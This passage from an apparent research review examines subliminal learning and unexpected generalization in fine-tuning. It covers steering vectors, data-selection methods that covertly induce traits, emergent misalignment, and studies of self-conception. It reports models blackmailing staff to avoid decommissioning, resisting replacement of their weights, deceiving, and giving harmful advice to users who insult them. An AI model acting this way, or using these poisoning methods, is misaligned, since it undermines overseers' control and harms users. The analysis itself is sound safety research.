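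The theorem covers only a single small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it does not guarantee that later steps stay aligned. A larger change in the teacher gives the student a clearer signal at first, but can leave a smaller fraction of the change recoverable over many steps. The theorem also applies only to a teacher whose weights have changed. It does not cover the most common version of the owl experiment, where the teacher is given a system prompt and keeps its original weights, so Δ is zero.

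*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examines what happens after the first step in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same weights, saw only random noise, and learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs. It then recognised 55.3% of digits on average across 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing.

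At each training step, the researchers compared the student's gradient with the gradient that would have improved its digit recognition. The two were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 on a scale where 1 means the same direction, but the similarity was positive on 78% of steps. When the researchers removed the part of each update that pointed towards better digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10.1%, but the student still matched the three meaningless outputs about as closely as before. Two students can evidently fit the same data equally well but differ in what else they learn.

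Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, used similar networks to argue that the student and teacher don't need closely matched starting weights. A student with new random weights in its hidden layers still learned to recognise digits if there were enough meaningless outputs. It also learned with one hidden layer more or fewer than the teacher, and even as a convolutional network. The output layers did matter. New random weights in the layer that produces the digit outputs kept accuracy at chance, and new weights in the layer that produces the meaningless outputs severely weakened the effect.

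Their explanation is that each meaningless output is a random projection of the teacher's internal representation of the image, like a shadow cast from one angle. A student that matches enough of these outputs on enough inputs has to build a similar representation. It can then recognise digits only if its digit layer, which this training doesn't change, can use that representation.

This does not contradict the theorem, which shows that shared weights are sufficient for one aligned step, not that they are necessary. It does undermine the common advice that a student with different starting weights is safe. But a language model has a single output layer for all its tokens, and Brockers and colleagues leave open whether their account applies to such models. Tang and colleagues found weak transfer between Pythia models whose starting weights differed in the output layers too. If the account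 applies to these models, training on similar text must have made their output layers compatible.

### Divergence tokens

Researchers have also studied which parts of the data carry the trait. Divergence tokens are tokens at positions where teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. After "412, 533," for example, an owl-loving teacher might predict 654 and a cat-loving one 655, although they agree almost everywhere else. According to Brockers and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues found that about 5% of tokens carry most of the signal. Nief and colleagues report that, in the same work, leaving the divergence tokens out of the loss eliminated transfer. This may explain why counts of individual numbers can miss so much, since the same number may be informative after one sequence but not after another, and a total over all rows mixes the two cases.

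Nief and colleagues' experiments with temperature fit this account. A love of cats transferred most strongly when the teacher always chose its most probable token. Given the same request, such a teacher produces the same text as its neutral counterpart until their top choices first differ. A love of eagles transferred better at higher temperatures. The researchers suggest that the eagle teacher was less confident at the important positions, so its less likely choices entered the data only through random sampling. If so, lowering the temperature to make two arms look more alike could weaken or strengthen a hidden difference.

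The signal is in the divergence tokens, but that doesn't explain why learning to write 654 should make a model like owls. An earlier proposal was that some number tokens are entangled with animal tokens, so that raising the probability of one also raises the other. But the trait still transferred when Schrodi and colleagues excluded the entangled tokens from training.

### Learning the teacher's steering vector

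Blank and colleagues offer a mechanism. They propose that a system prompt such as "You love cats" acts on the model much like a steering vector, and that the student learns that vector. They define two averages over a set of number requests x:

v_teacher = average of [h_original(trait prompt, x) − h_original(neutral prompt, x)]

v_student = average of [h_student(neutral prompt, x) − h_original(neutral prompt, x)]

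Here h stands for the activations in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. The teacher vector, v_teacher, is the change in h that the trait prompt causes in the original model, and the student vector is the change in h that fine-tuning caused in the student. During training, the student vector became increasingly aligned with v_teacher. For control students trained on neutral numbers, the cosine similarity between the two vectors stayed at about 0.1.

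The researchers tested whether v_teacher is necessary by keeping the trait prompt but removing this direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers. Students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the trait. The researchers tested whether v_teacher is sufficient by dropping the trait prompt and adding v_teacher to the original model's activations. Students trained on the numbers this model wrote acquired the trait.

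Blank and colleagues tested v_student without further training. Adding the vector to the original model made it express the trait much more often. Replacing the student's activations along v_student with the original model's removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour. Some of it remained, so they do not claim that the vector explains everything. They obtained similar results with code, paraphrased text, and a teacher that had acquired its trait through fine-tuning.

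Their account explains how training on numbers can give a model an opinion about cats. A steering vector has effects that a reader would recognise, such as more talk of cats, and side effects peculiar to that model, such as producing certain numbers slightly more often. Filtering removes the recognisable effects but leaves the side effects in the data. The student learns to reproduce these side effects by learning the vector, which also produces the recognisable effects.

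The account also predicts that students will come to favour an animal more when v_teacher works better as a steering vector for it. Blank and colleagues tested this on 16 animals and found a correlation of 0.75 in Qwen. Preferences for the four animals where steering had no effect did not transfer. Steering worked well for peacocks, but students came to favour them only when the researchers extended training from two passes through the data to ten.

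Students even learned random vectors, which had no recognisable effect on their behaviour. Two students in an ablation could therefore differ internally without any of the laboratory's behavioural tests detecting it.

### Where the accounts conflict

In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) compared teachers given a system prompt with teachers steered directly with a vector, using Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Students of steered teachers imitated the vector, with a sharp peak at the layer where the researchers had applied it. Students of prompted teachers showed no such peak, although they had acquired the preference about as strongly or more so. Hadley and Gultepe also froze the student's weights and trained only a steering vector on each dataset. This transferred the preference better than LoRA did when the numbers came from steered teachers, but failed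 to transfer it when they came from prompted teachers.

Some of the disagreement may come from the methods. Hadley and Gultepe derived their reference vector from requests such as "Tell me about cats", not from the teacher's system prompt, so that teacher's student could have learned a different vector. This objection doesn't apply to the vectors they trained from scratch, but they added those at a single layer, while Blank and colleagues added theirs at every layer in several tests. The models differed too, and results for Llama 3.1 8B again vary between studies. It acquired the preferences almost completely from Hadley and Gultepe's prompted teachers, but barely at all in Hu and colleagues' standard setup. For now, a single steering vector seems to describe some cases of transfer well and others only partly.

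Hadley and Gultepe's comparison matters for ablations whichever side is right about prompted teachers. If a dataset reflects how its teacher acquired a trait, two teachers with the same trait are not interchangeable. For example, one arm of an ablation might be written by a model with a constitution in its system prompt, and another by a model fine-tuned on that constitution. Students trained on the two arms could differ even if the teachers behave identically in every test.

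They also found signs that accidental features of the weights help carry the signal. Adding identical random noise to the teacher's and student's weights made transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. If transfer relied on meaningful associations, such as one between cats and the number nine, noise should have weakened it. The researchers tried only one version of this test, on about eight animals, and acknowledge that it does not prove that noise causes transfer in ordinary models.

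The accounts give different answers about which matched pairs of datasets are at risk.

| Account | Pairs most at risk | Pairs it suggests are safer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared starting weights | the student starts from the weights that a fine-tuned teacher started from | the teacher comes from a separately initialised model |
| Compatible output layers | teacher and student have similar output layers, possibly including any two models of one family | the two models have unrelated output layers |
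| Divergence tokens | the two teachers' top choices differ at some positions, even if these are few | the top choices agree throughout |
| Steering vectors | the system prompts differ by a consistent shift in activations that also changes behaviour | no single vector captures the difference between the prompts |

Relying on the last column would be unwise, because transfer between separately initialised models does occur, and Hadley and Gultepe's prompted students acquired strong preferences without any steering vector that the researchers could find. The most exposed design is also among the most convenient. In it, a laboratory fine-tunes a model on text that the same model wrote, with a different system prompt for each arm, and every account predicts a risk.

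The steering account is hard to apply to self-descriptions. Blank and colleagues worked mostly with short prompts about one preference, emotion or persona. With a long self-description, a single vector may capture a warm tone well but detailed claims about weights and copies badly. The tone could then pass to the student through unrelated text without the claims, and a researcher might wrongly attribute the tone's effect to the claims.

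### Selecting rows from existing data

In all these experiments, a model with the trait wrote the data. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, dispensed with that. Their method, logit-linear selection, chooses rows from a dataset that already exists. They mainly use preference data, in which each row has a prompt p, a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻. To produce a trait described by a system prompt s, they use a model to score each row:

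score = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

The score is high if the trait prompt strengthens the model's preference for r⁺ over r⁻. The researchers keep the highest-scoring rows and train a student on them without the trait prompt.

The theory behind the method is that a model's log probabilities are approximately linear, in the sense that

log P(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

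where φ turns a system prompt into a vector and ψ does the same for a prompt and its response. These vectors have roughly 10,000 dimensions. A row's score then measures how far it points in the direction of the trait. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes with the same title, derive the consequence: fine-tuning moves the model in a direction that depends on the sum of its training rows, so many weak correlations can add up to a strong one.

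Suppose the scores in a dataset of 740,000 rows follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The scores of 25,000 randomly chosen rows will typically sum to within a few hundred of zero, because positive and negative scores cancel, while the 25,000 highest scores will sum to about 56,000.

Hu and colleagues used a small OLMo model to select 25,000 of 740,000 preference pairs, once for sycophancy and once for misalignment. Models trained on the selected pairs showed more of the intended trait than models trained on a random selection. This was true of the OLMo model and four others. Aden-Ali and colleagues made student models answer in a language that did not appear in the selected data.

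The success across models is hard to square with the idea that hidden signals depend on one model's quirks. Aden-Ali and colleagues attribute it to ψ being similar in different models. This similarity seems to help only a little with number sequences. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, transfer was weaker than within one model even when the target student ranked another model's sequences by its own scores. Ordinary prose may contain more of what models have in common. It may also contain faint but readable clues, such as a slightly more flattering tone, which a person would notice only by comparing thousands of rows. Selected data can therefore make it hard to tell hidden transmission from odd generalization.

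In an ablation, filtering only one arm is itself an intervention. If a laboratory uses a model to discard responses that seem out of character, but only in the arm with the self-description, the remaining rows may reflect the filtering model's biases even though no text has been rewritten. In the invented calculation, discarding the 2% of rows with the lowest trait scores and then drawing 25,000 of the rest would raise the expected sum of their trait scores to about 1,200, roughly eight times its standard deviation. A filter whose judgements had a correlation of only 0.1 with the trait would raise it by about 120, which is less than one standard deviation. Routine clean-up is therefore much less dangerous than deliberate selection, but a filter that keeps only the best few per cent of responses comes closer to it. Using the same filter on both arms only partly helps, since it may reject different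 kinds of response from each teacher.

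## Narrow training data with unexpected broad effects

Odd generalization, unlike hidden transmission, needs neither a teacher with the trait nor a model that selects rows for it.

### Insecure code and the reason for wanting it

In the insecure-code study of February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on conversations in which the assistant's replies contained security flaws. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the resulting emergent misalignment included toxic answers to general questions and was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

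Two control datasets did not produce this broad misalignment. One contains secure code and differs from the original in most of its text. The other, an educational version, contains nearly the same insecure code as the original and matches it in subject, format and almost everything else the assistant writes. If the loss covers only the assistant's replies, as is common in this kind of training, students trained on the original and educational data even learn to predict nearly the same tokens. The user's request differs, which changes the meaning of the reply. In the educational version the user asks for the insecure code, while in the original the assistant slips a vulnerability into the work of someone who did not ask for one.

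These datasets therefore match in behaviour if it is described as "writing insecure code", but differ if it is described as "harming a user who trusts the code". The models trained on them later behaved differently from each other, which fits the second description.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) discusses one explanation, the persona selection model. On this view, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during its first training, and fine-tuning data then acts as evidence about which of them the assistant is. In Bayesian terms,

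P(character | data) ∝ P(character) × P(data | character)

A malicious programmer is much more likely than a careful one to add vulnerabilities that nobody requested, so training examples that contain them raise the odds of the malicious character. Examples where the flawed code was written for a class barely change those odds, because either programmer might write it.

The teaching version may still look more harmless than it is, because tests with ordinary questions can miss a trait that appears only in certain contexts. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, studied a related technique called inoculation prompting, in which a system prompt openly requests bad behaviour during training so that the model will not behave that way without the prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples of an assistant gaming the grading criterion in minor tasks, under a prompt that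 made passing the grading script its only goal. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, about as often as the untrained model. When ordinary answers under an ordinary prompt made up 80% of the training data, the rate under the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7%, while the rate under the ordinary prompt barely changed. These results don't prove that models trained on the teaching version have a hidden problem, but researchers who want to rule one out should also test them with requests that sound like a lesson.

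### Outdated bird names

Betley and colleagues published a more innocent-looking example later in 2025. Each row contains a request to name a bird species and an answer drawn from 208 American bird names that appear in Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) but are no longer used. According to Clarke and colleagues, GPT-4.1 took on a broad nineteenth-century persona after training on these answers, while the effect was much weaker in open-weight models.

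The names come from a book, so there is no teacher model whose traits could leak. But only someone who knows birds would see the relevant difference in content, which is that names like "Swallow-tailed Hawk" are outdated and names like "Sharp-shinned Hawk" are still in use. A judge who compared a list of outdated names with a list of current ones for topic, length and format would have good reason to call them matched.

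Clarke and colleagues used such a pair of lists to show that the effect of some training rows can depend on the other rows in the set. They put the name Michael before requests with outdated answers, and James or Alice before requests answered with current names from the same book. After training on 600 outdated rows alone, the students showed the nineteenth-century persona in at most 10.0% of their answers to general questions that mentioned Michael. When the researchers added 20,000 rows with current names, Gemma-3-4b-it showed the persona in 77.3% of these answers and Qwen3-8B in 71.9%. Both models still showed it only rarely when a question mentioned another name.

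Longer training is an unlikely explanation. In a parallel experiment, a teacher instructed to speak German wrote 5,000 number sequences for a user called Michael. Students trained on these alone never answered in German, even when trained for as many steps as the largest mixture required. Students trained on these plus 100,000 ordinary sequences gave German answers to 72.0% of the prompts that mentioned Michael.

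The researchers suggest an explanation based on regression. Suppose a model's tendency to sound old-fashioned is the sum of a weight *a* for bird questions and a weight *b* for the name Michael. Every outdated row contains both, so these rows determine only *a* + *b*. Regularisation, the pressure to fit data with small weights, favours assigning most of the sum to *a*, which doesn't affect questions about other subjects. The rows with current names contain bird questions but neither Michael nor outdated answers. They push *a* towards zero, so *b* has to account for the effect, and the model then tends to sound old-fashioned in any conversation that includes the name Michael.

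The data common to both arms of an ablation can affect the difference between them, though people usually interpret the result as if shared data had no effect. In the invented laboratory's experiment, both arms contain the same 5,000 good conversations, but in one arm these also contrast with the 1,000 passages of self-description. A different set of shared conversations might widen the seven-point gap or remove it, even if the matching were perfect.

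### Attitudes shown only through body language

*Story Imprinting*, published in September 2026, describes a more tightly controlled comparison. The researchers fine-tuned assistants on stories, typically 500 to 1,000 words long, about two people. In each training example, the user asks for a story and the assistant writes it. The researchers then tested the assistants on tasks other than storytelling.

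In one experiment they varied only how a character feels about a task:

1. GPT-5.4-mini wrote dialogues of twelve messages, in which one character competently helps another with a spreadsheet or with a trouble such as grief. Neither character expresses a preference about the task.
2. Kimi-K2 turned the dialogues into prose and kept every spoken line. For one arm, its instructions were to suggest, through body language and actions, that the helper likes spreadsheets and dislikes giving emotional support. For another arm the attitudes were reversed. For the neutral arm it described ordinary actions and surroundings.
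3. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked for passages that named the helper's preference, and the researchers discarded a story if either model found one. The phrase "a posture of someone leaning into unwanted labor" disqualified a story, while "Her grip tightened on the pen, knuckles pale" did not.
4. The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories per arm, with four random seeds, and asked it to choose between pairs of tasks.

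| How often Kimi-K2.6 chose | No fine-tuning | Neutral stories | Helper likes spreadsheets | Helper dislikes spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets over emotional support | 36% | 43% | 66% | 16% |
| Logic puzzles over comforting entertainment | 38% | 36% | 61% | 32% |

The stories contained no tasks of the kinds in the second row, so the students had learned something broader than an opinion about spreadsheets. An attitude towards Latin and botany passed on in the same way. Kimi-K2.6 chose Latin 81% of the time when the helper in the stories seemed to like it, and 22% of the time when the helper seemed to dislike it.

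The arms are well matched on what the characters say, since all three drew on the same pool of dialogues. They are also fairly well matched on overall mood, because both non-neutral arms contain liking and disliking and differ in which task is liked and which is disliked. The filter could still have removed different dialogues from each arm. More importantly, it removed only explicit statements, and the researchers deliberately left in the body language. Hao and Ho used a model to keep preferences out of their identity statements, but their conclusion is justified only if that model detected cues as indirect as a tightened grip.

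The cause is visible to a reader here, but hidden transmission might add to the effect. Kimi-K2 had information about each helper's attitude when it wrote the narration, and judging by its name, it may share a base with the student, Kimi-K2.6. The researchers also trained GPT-4.1, from a different family, on the same stories. It chose spreadsheets 67% of the time in one arm and 19% in the other, a gap of 48 points compared with 50 for Kimi-K2.6. Since number sequences usually transmit traits much more weakly between families, the readable narration probably explains most of the spreadsheet result. The Latin result is less clear, because the gap was 59 points for Kimi-K2.6 and only 28 for GPT-4.1. Some hidden transmission could explain that difference, or the two models may just respond differently to stories.

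The GPT-4.1 results also show why the neutral arm matters. Neutral stories alone, which expressed no attitude toward spreadsheets, moved the model substantially away from them. Someone who compared only the 19% with the untrained model's 24% would have attributed the drop to the characters' dislike.

### Which characters the assistant takes after

*Story Imprinting* found that a small share of training stories can change an assistant's behaviour. It trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories in which one character advises another. In 100 of them (1.7%), the adviser responds to an insult with subtly harmful advice. The resulting assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user insulted it, compared with 0.9% after training on harmless stories alone, and never did so with polite users. Some of this effect may come from the assistant trying to placate an unhappy user. When the insult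 was unrelated to the earlier advice, the effect of the 100 stories disappeared, although training on 2,000 such stories still produced unsafe recommendations in 8.4% to 64.4% of cases, depending on the scenario. A comparison of average behaviour in two datasets could easily miss a difference in 1.7% of the stories.

The kind of character matters too. The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories about a friendly, helpful adviser and 4,000 about a contrasting character. In half of each set, somebody forbids something, and the character then starts bringing up facts about an animal. For example, the helpful character talks about bees and the dismissive one about crows. The researchers could then tell which character the assistant had taken after by which animal it brought up. They also trained student models with the two animals swapped, in case one was easier to pick up.

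The assistant adopted the helpful character's tracer in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. The gap was much smaller, about 30% versus 20%, when the contrasting character politely sought help instead of giving it.

Swapping the animals cannot remove every difference between the characters. A dismissive character gives short replies, which leave less room to mention bees or crows. In the paper's sample stories, the helpful character mentions crows in six replies, while the dismissive one mentions bees in two. If that is typical, the student received more training on the helpful character's tracer. However, when a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, it favoured the dismissive character's tracer instead. Unequal training alone would not produce this reversal. The student had learned both habits and used the one belonging to the character it resembled.

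Hidden transmission could also be a concern here, because Kimi-K2.6 wrote these stories itself. But each student trained on both kinds of character, and the tracers are easy to see in the text. GPT-4.1, trained on the same mixture, also resembled the helpful character more, though it showed both tracers less often.

### University names that play no part in the plot

The most tightly matched comparison in *Story Imprinting* varies only the names of universities. GPT-5.4-mini wrote stories in which the helper has a branded mug or sweatshirt, with a placeholder for the university's name. When the other character says they are confused, the helper starts to mention either otters or octopuses. The researchers then filled in the names to make two datasets. In one, the helpers who mention otters have items from elite universities such as Yale, and those who mention octopuses have items from less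 prestigious ones such as Wichita State. The other dataset reverses this pairing.

The researchers give two reasons for the placeholder. A model that knows a character went to MIT might add related details, such as a home in Boston. It might also leave subliminal traces, a risk for which they cite Cloud and colleagues. The placeholder hides the name from the writing model, so the model cannot do either in response to it. The two datasets contain the same stories, so they share a source as well as nearly every word.

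GPT-4.1 still adopted the elite characters' animal in 49.6% of conversations and the other animal in 21.7%. The elite characters' animal remained the more common choice with other pairs of animals and with more or less narration, but the size of the gap varied. More narration increased the gap for otters and octopuses from 22 to 28 percentage points and reduced the gap for dolphins and elephants from 25 to 3. For Kimi-K2.6, the gap was about 32 points at one learning rate and 3 at another.

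University names also affected opinions. The researchers wrote 3,000 stories in which a character argues that morality should prioritise future generations, and 3,000 in which a character argues for people alive today. They assigned elite universities to one side or the other, or to both equally. The figures show how often GPT-4.1 favoured the future:

| Training | Open questions about moral priorities | Choice between two charities |
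|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 16.3% |
| Elite universities on both sides equally | 27.5% | 69.2% |
| Elite universities on the future side | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Elite universities on the present side | 21.1% | 44.8% |

A second unexpected result in the charity column is that training on stories that gave both positions equal space and spread prestige evenly moved the model by 53 points. A researcher who had trained only on the stories where advocates for the future came from elite universities, and compared the result with the untrained model, would have attributed a large shift to the universities even though they contributed almost nothing to it.

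### Business training and dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7

Such effects have also appeared in a commercial model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 states that the previous version, Opus 4.7, was trained in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and omitted it from Opus 4.8's training. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulated retail business, Opus 4.8 did not repeat the misconduct, but it fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals.

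This finding is at best suggestive evidence of odd generalization. Anthropic gives no rates and no matched comparison, and the two models may differ in many other ways. The company also does not describe the training in enough detail to show how odd the outcome was. If the training rewarded profitable deals, and bluffing was profitable, dishonesty is roughly what one would expect.

Other evidence suggests that ordinary-looking data can have such effects. Ye and colleagues searched for datasets that read like normal training data but induce one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm. They collected 6,575, typically with about 150 examples each. Although the search used a single small model, many of the datasets also induced the behaviours in models from other families. Because the researchers were looking for such datasets, the total is weak evidence of how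 often they arise by accident.

### Whether the comparison or the description is at fault

One could reply that these cases don't count against matched-content ablations. In each case the readable text caused the change, so the comparison worked, but the researchers described the text too narrowly. On this view, they should have labeled "insecure code" as "insecure code for a user who did not ask for it".

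This account fits the insecure-code study and its teaching version, where Betley and colleagues changed the request on purpose and the result improved the description. It fits less well when the difference is unintended. Suppose the invented laboratory's self-description worked only because of its solemn tone. Relabelling it "a solemn self-description" would make the claim accurate but would not support the original conclusion that telling a model what it is helps.

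A better label also requires knowing which feature mattered, which is rarely clear from a single comparison. Even the university experiment doesn't settle this, because the elite names are also more famous and mostly shorter than the others, and a few belong to universities outside the United States. The names certainly caused the difference, but "prestige" is an interpretation of what they have in common. The model may be deferring to prestigious sources, but the researchers prefer the explanation that it represents the assistant as similar to people from such universities.

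Even a perfect label for the ingredient would not be enough, because the effect also depends on other things. The outdated bird names had little effect on the small models until current names were added, and the dolphin and elephant gap nearly vanished when the stories contained more scenery. When a single pair of well-matched datasets produces a difference, the safest claim is that this text, in this mixture and with these training settings, changed this model. To attribute the change to the self-description, the laboratory would need to show that the result holds when the tone and the accompanying conversations change.

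## Self-conception and character-training studies examined for hidden differences

Several real studies resemble the invented laboratory's work. In these studies, researchers train a model on text about its values or nature, then attribute a change in its behaviour to the meaning of that text. Whether a hidden difference could have contributed to the change depends mostly on who wrote the text, what instructions they followed, and how closely the writer is related to the model being trained.

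### Training Claude on reasons as well as actions

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent facing decommissioning can blackmail an employee over an affair. Others tempt the agent to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22% of these tests on average.

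Claude wrote tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, and the researchers sampled replies to them. A model judge discarded every reply in which the assistant took the unethical option. Training on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. The researchers then sampled replies under an added system prompt, applied the same kind of filter, and removed the prompt before training. With the best prompt they tried, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. Because the assistant refuses the unethical option in both datasets, the researchers attributed the further drop to the ethical reasoning visible in its replies and concluded that "the reasons matter more than the actions".

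The arms match on the kind of dilemma, the model that wrote the replies and the option the assistant refused. Kutasov and colleagues also repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each arm and got similar results, so the number of examples does not explain the gap. Their length might explain it, since replies that reason about ethics may contain more tokens. The filter probably also kept different dilemmas in each arm. Without the added prompt, the model gives in more often on the most tempting dilemmas, so the filter removes more of them, and the student sees fewer examples of the dilemmas on which it most needs training. Using 8,000 transcripts per arm corrects this only if both arms cover the same 8,000 dilemmas, and the researchers do not report whether they do.

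Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account for general readers, attributes the fall to 3% to "rewriting the responses". The technical version instead describes sampling new replies under an added prompt. This difference can affect how closely the training sets match, because a new sample can differ from the original anywhere, including in parts that a rewrite might leave unchanged.

The arms also differ in how much they push the student to change. In the 15% arm, the student trained on its own replies minus the bad ones. A model learns nothing, on average, from its own unfiltered samples, because its divergence from itself is zero. Filtering raises the divergence to −log p, where p is the share of replies that pass, so a 78% pass rate gives 0.25 nats for an entire reply. An added prompt can shift the probability of almost every word. A shift of only 0.001 nats per token adds up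 to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens, four times the divergence from filtering. Part of the gap between 15% and 3% could therefore reflect a stronger training signal, whatever the prompt was about.

One of the researchers' own observations fits this idea. Misbehaviour fell further when they put a ruthless system prompt ("You stop at nothing to achieve your goals") before well-behaved replies during training. Such replies are less likely after that prompt, so training on them changes the weights more.

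### The resemblance to the owl experiment

This procedure is the same as the owl experiment except for its subject, with one model as both teacher and student. Removing the added prompt before training is essential because, as Anthropic notes in a post on inoculation prompting, training with a trait-eliciting prompt in place can prevent hidden transmission. Replies sampled without an added prompt serve as the neutral-teacher control. If the filter did not distort the comparison, this control shows that the added prompt caused the improvement, but not that the readable reasoning did.

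Other experiments suggest that a hidden route is plausible. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) uses the same design with the opposite trait. One Qwen teacher has a prompt calling it "an evil and misaligned AI", and a control teacher has a benign prompt. The design follows earlier work in which number sequences written under such a prompt made students broadly misaligned. Good conduct can also spread. In the distillation experiments of *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a well-behaved teacher repaired misaligned students regardless of which model had written the responses. However, that teacher apparently influenced the students through its probabilities, whereas Claude's student was trained only on sampled text.

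Dubiński and colleagues found that sampled replies can carry a trait even when they are about another subject, in this case letter counting. A short prompt about character is also the kind that Blank and colleagues found student models could learn as a steering vector. Minh Le co-wrote both the owl study and *Teaching Claude Why*, but Kutasov and colleagues do not discuss the resemblance.

Unlike in rows of numbers, the trait is explicit in the data from Kutasov and colleagues. Their best added prompt describes an AI that is "deeply opposed to deception" and operates "transparently within established societal rules". In their printed sample reply, the assistant writes, "I am explicitly opposed to deception and must operate transparently within established rules". The student therefore still trained on much of the prompt, reworded in the first person. This makes it more likely that the cause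 can be read in the data, but it also means that the comparison does not isolate reasoning. The student may have learned from the assistant's description of itself, which is what the invented laboratory wanted to test.

### Advice about other people's dilemmas

A smaller dataset provides better evidence against a hidden cause. In it, users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and the assistant never has to resist temptation itself. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, matching the result of training on 85 million tokens of the original dilemmas.

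Sonnet 4 wrote each reply in two stages. It first answered with part of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a statement of how the model should think and act, in its system prompt. A new instance of Claude then saw the conversation and the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrote the reply to fit that section better. When the researchers left out the rewrite, misbehaviour was 19%. The replies with and without the rewrite answer the same requests, so this is the best-matched comparison in the study.

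The replies from the first stage barely improved on the original 22%, even though their writer already had part of the constitution in its prompt. If hidden traces of a prompted teacher accounted for most of the effect, those replies should have been effective too. The rewrite might have added hidden traces of its own, since Gisler and colleagues showed that a teacher's paraphrases can transmit its preferences, but it is hard to see why a second prompted pass would transmit so much more than the first. The simpler explanation is that the rewrite improved the advice.

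Some of that advice is directly relevant to the tests. In a transcript the researchers picked at random, a security engineer for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold and says the decision belongs with the grid's operations teams, its executives and perhaps its regulators. A student model that learns this deference to human oversight may be less likely to blackmail the person shutting it down.

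*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), however, found that teachers that wrote safer responses did not reliably produce safer students, even though some teachers shared a base model with their student. Neither the visible quality of the responses nor a shared base model is enough to predict how safe the student will be.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on invented documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This comparison is looser because the baseline skips the documents, so the two conditions differ in the amount of training as well as its subject. A pretrained model with the constitution in its prompt wrote an early set of the stories, so a hidden contribution is possible here too. The researchers emphasised psychological skills such as setting boundaries, but they are unsure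 which feature of the stories matters and acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

### Five answers to what "I" refers to

In October 2026, Hao and Ho reported a more direct study of self-conception. They trained five open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b and Gemma-4-31B-it, on five accounts of what the model is: its weights, its running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. Each account defines what counts as the same self and what would end it. The weights version, for example, includes the line "You end when that tensor no longer exists anywhere."

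The researchers wrote 100 questions about identity, and Claude Opus 5 paraphrased each one 11 times, which gave 1,200 dialogues for each self-conception. Claude Opus 4.6 was shown the definition of the self-conception and wrote the answers. Opus 5 then reviewed every question and answer to keep out preferences, intentions, value judgements and claims of consciousness.

In the main test, an operator proposes to end one attribute of the model's deployment, for example by replacing its parameters and deleting every copy of the old ones, and leaves the decision to the model. Hao and Ho report that each variant was more likely than the untrained model to reject the loss of the attribute it identified with. The increases were 45 percentage points for weights, 52 for the running process, 27 for the family, 8 for the goal and 24 for preferences. Rejection rates fell in 14 of the 20 cases where a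 variant faced the loss of an attribute it did not identify with. They conclude that a self-conception redirects resistance to change and does not raise it overall.

These increases cannot all be measured from the untrained models, which already rejected a change of preferences 97% of the time. Averaging the rates that Hao and Ho list for each of the five models gives the following rejection rates, with each variant's own attribute in bold:

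| Trained to identify with | Parameters | Running process | Model family | Goal | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 53% | 29% | 39% | 69% | 97% |
| Weights | **71%** | 11% | 52% | 52% | 74% |
| Running process | 59% | **62%** | 72% | 85% | 90% |
| Model family | 5% | 3% | **82%** | 33% | 41% |
| Goal | 11% | 4% | 38% | **69%** | 64% |
| Preferences | 23% | 9% | 71% | 76% | **91%** |

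Relative to the untrained models, the changes are +18, +32, +43, 0 and −6 points. The published figures are close to the differences between each variant and the average of the other four, which are +47, +55, +24, +8 and +24. Charts in the paper's appendix use that comparison.

Most of the weights variant's lead comes from the other variants, especially the family variant, becoming more willing to give up their parameters. The averages also hide reversals. Untrained Gemma always rejected a restart of its process, but after training to identify with that process, it rejected one only 22% of the time. The untrained average for parameters is unreliable because gpt-oss-120b reached a decision in only 9 of 64 attempts.

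The claim about redirected resistance is better supported. Relative to the untrained models, 14 of the 20 changes for other attributes are still negative. The main exception is the process variant, which also became more protective of its family and its goal. In a separate test, the models chose which attributes to carry over to a second deployment. The weights variants ranked their parameters first 90% of the time, compared with 5% for the untrained models, so at least some self-conceptions clearly affect what a model chooses.

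### Whether the training data can explain the effects

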